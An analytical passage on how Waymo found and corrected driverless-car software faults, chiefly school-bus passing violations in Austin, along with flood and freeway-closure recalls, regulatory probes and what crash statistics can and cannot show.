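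Flagging worked at least partly. According to NHTSA's recall report, field monitoring found the first event, and engineers identified the fault in October while investigating an increase in such passes. The report doesn't say when anyone first looked at the September event, or whether software, a person or a news report drew attention to it.

It is harder to tell whether the correction failed. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the hotfix but doesn't describe the tests. Austin's district counted five violations between 5 and 20 November. Some of the cars involved may not have received the hotfix yet, but that delay can't explain the violations in December and January.

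The cars may have been passing buses for more than one reason. Austin had documented 19 violations by 20 November, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's violations are missing from Waymo's list. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News that some cars didn't stop at all before passing, whereas the recall describes cars that had stopped or were stopping.

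The violation on 12 January happened differently. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

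Retraining the driver to stay stopped wouldn't have prevented this, because it stayed stopped until a person gave it wrong information. A simulation could have exposed the weakness only if it included assistants who make mistakes. The driver's perception may have contributed too, since the car needed a person's help with flashing red lights and two stop arms in clear daylight. The NTSB hadn't determined the cause when it published this preliminary account in March 2026.

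In early December, Hafezizadeh lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed. Waymo described the session as collecting data on light patterns. It would also have been a weak check of the fix, because if a car fails at one stopped bus in 1,000, 100 approaches have only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

#### Whether the fix helped

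Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update, but Austin's numbers are too small to confirm this. The district counted 14 violations in roughly 11 weeks of school before 5 November, or about 1.3 a week. Its count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school, or about one a week. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

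NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. This doesn't mean that incidents became more frequent, because the August release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before that date, and NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate fell by more than half. NHTSA marked the real totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

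The new query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the investigation from October 2025. NHTSA is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In mid-November 2026 it still listed the query as open and had made no finding. NHTSA could ask for a wider recall, while the NTSB can only make recommendations. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Schools were closed for part of that time, and not every incident leads to a citation.

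The most useful missing number is how often Waymo cars encounter a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for this number for each car, along with every relevant test, simulation and software change. NHTSA could calculate the failure rate before and after the hotfix from the number of encounters and incidents for each software version, but its public summary of the query gives neither count.

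All 519 of Austin's school buses carry cameras, which recorded the violations independently of Waymo's software. Outsiders therefore know more about the violations than they otherwise would, and the district could challenge Waymo's claim that it had fixed the problem. On 24 November, before any recall, NHTSA's head of defects investigation, Topka (2025), cited the district's 19 incidents in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* and asked whether Waymo would file a recall.

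Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Austin issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, and that Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said its cars do better than people around school buses. Austin's police reply that about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester didn't receive a second. Waymo's fleet meets far more buses than one person does, so its 24 violations aren't directly comparable with one person's record. But all its cars run the same driving software, so a successful correction should reach them all.

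### Floods and closed freeways

In May 2026 Waymo filed a recall for a fault that doesn't seem to have been a regression. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on 20 April an empty car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove in anyway. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

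In this case the driver recognised the hazard but still chose the wrong action. The fault may have existed for years before a car encountered this kind of flood, or earlier events may have gone unflagged. Waymo had shown a simulated flooded cul-de-sac two months earlier, so it could generate such scenes, but the recall report doesn't say whether it had tested the driver on faster roads that were flooded.

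On the day of the event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. These restrictions reduce the risk without retraining the driving software. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed its report, so the report describes no validation, and NHTSA asked the company for the missing description of the fix.

In another Waymo recall from 2026, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. NHTSA says Waymo restricted freeway driving while it developed an update to detect and avoid these zones. The software apparently needs to improve at both recognising the zones and deciding what to do. NHTSA doesn't say in its notice whether the fault was new or how Waymo would test the update.

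Waymo could have responded to the school-bus fault in the same way, by keeping its cars off the road at school-run times. Austin's school district asked it to do this, and according to CBS News, the company refused.

### What the crash record measures

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had a 68% lower rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. Needless braking should cause a car to be rear-ended more often, so the 40% figure is some reassurance about it.

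Companies must report even minor crashes to the federal government, while the figures for human drivers include only crashes that police recorded. To make the two comparable, the researchers read each Waymo report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Another reader might judge some crashes differently, but it would take a great many such changes to remove a 68% gap.

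This is good evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers do, but little evidence of how well Waymo finds and fixes a particular fault. According to the recall report, the school-bus fault caused no collisions, so the crash rate would have been the same whether the hotfix had eliminated it or done nothing.

Even a fault that causes crashes can go undetected in the total number of crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and has one police-reportable crash per million miles. It will have about 200 crashes a year, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 14. A fault that added two crashes a year would not be noticeable in that total, even if both involved children near a school bus.

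To judge the loop of finding and fixing faults, outsiders would need to know how often each fault occurs per opportunity, before and after its fix, and how long the fix took. Waymo finished installing the school-bus hotfix eight weeks after the first known event. If the violations that continued into 2026 had the same cause, an effective fix took at least twice as long.
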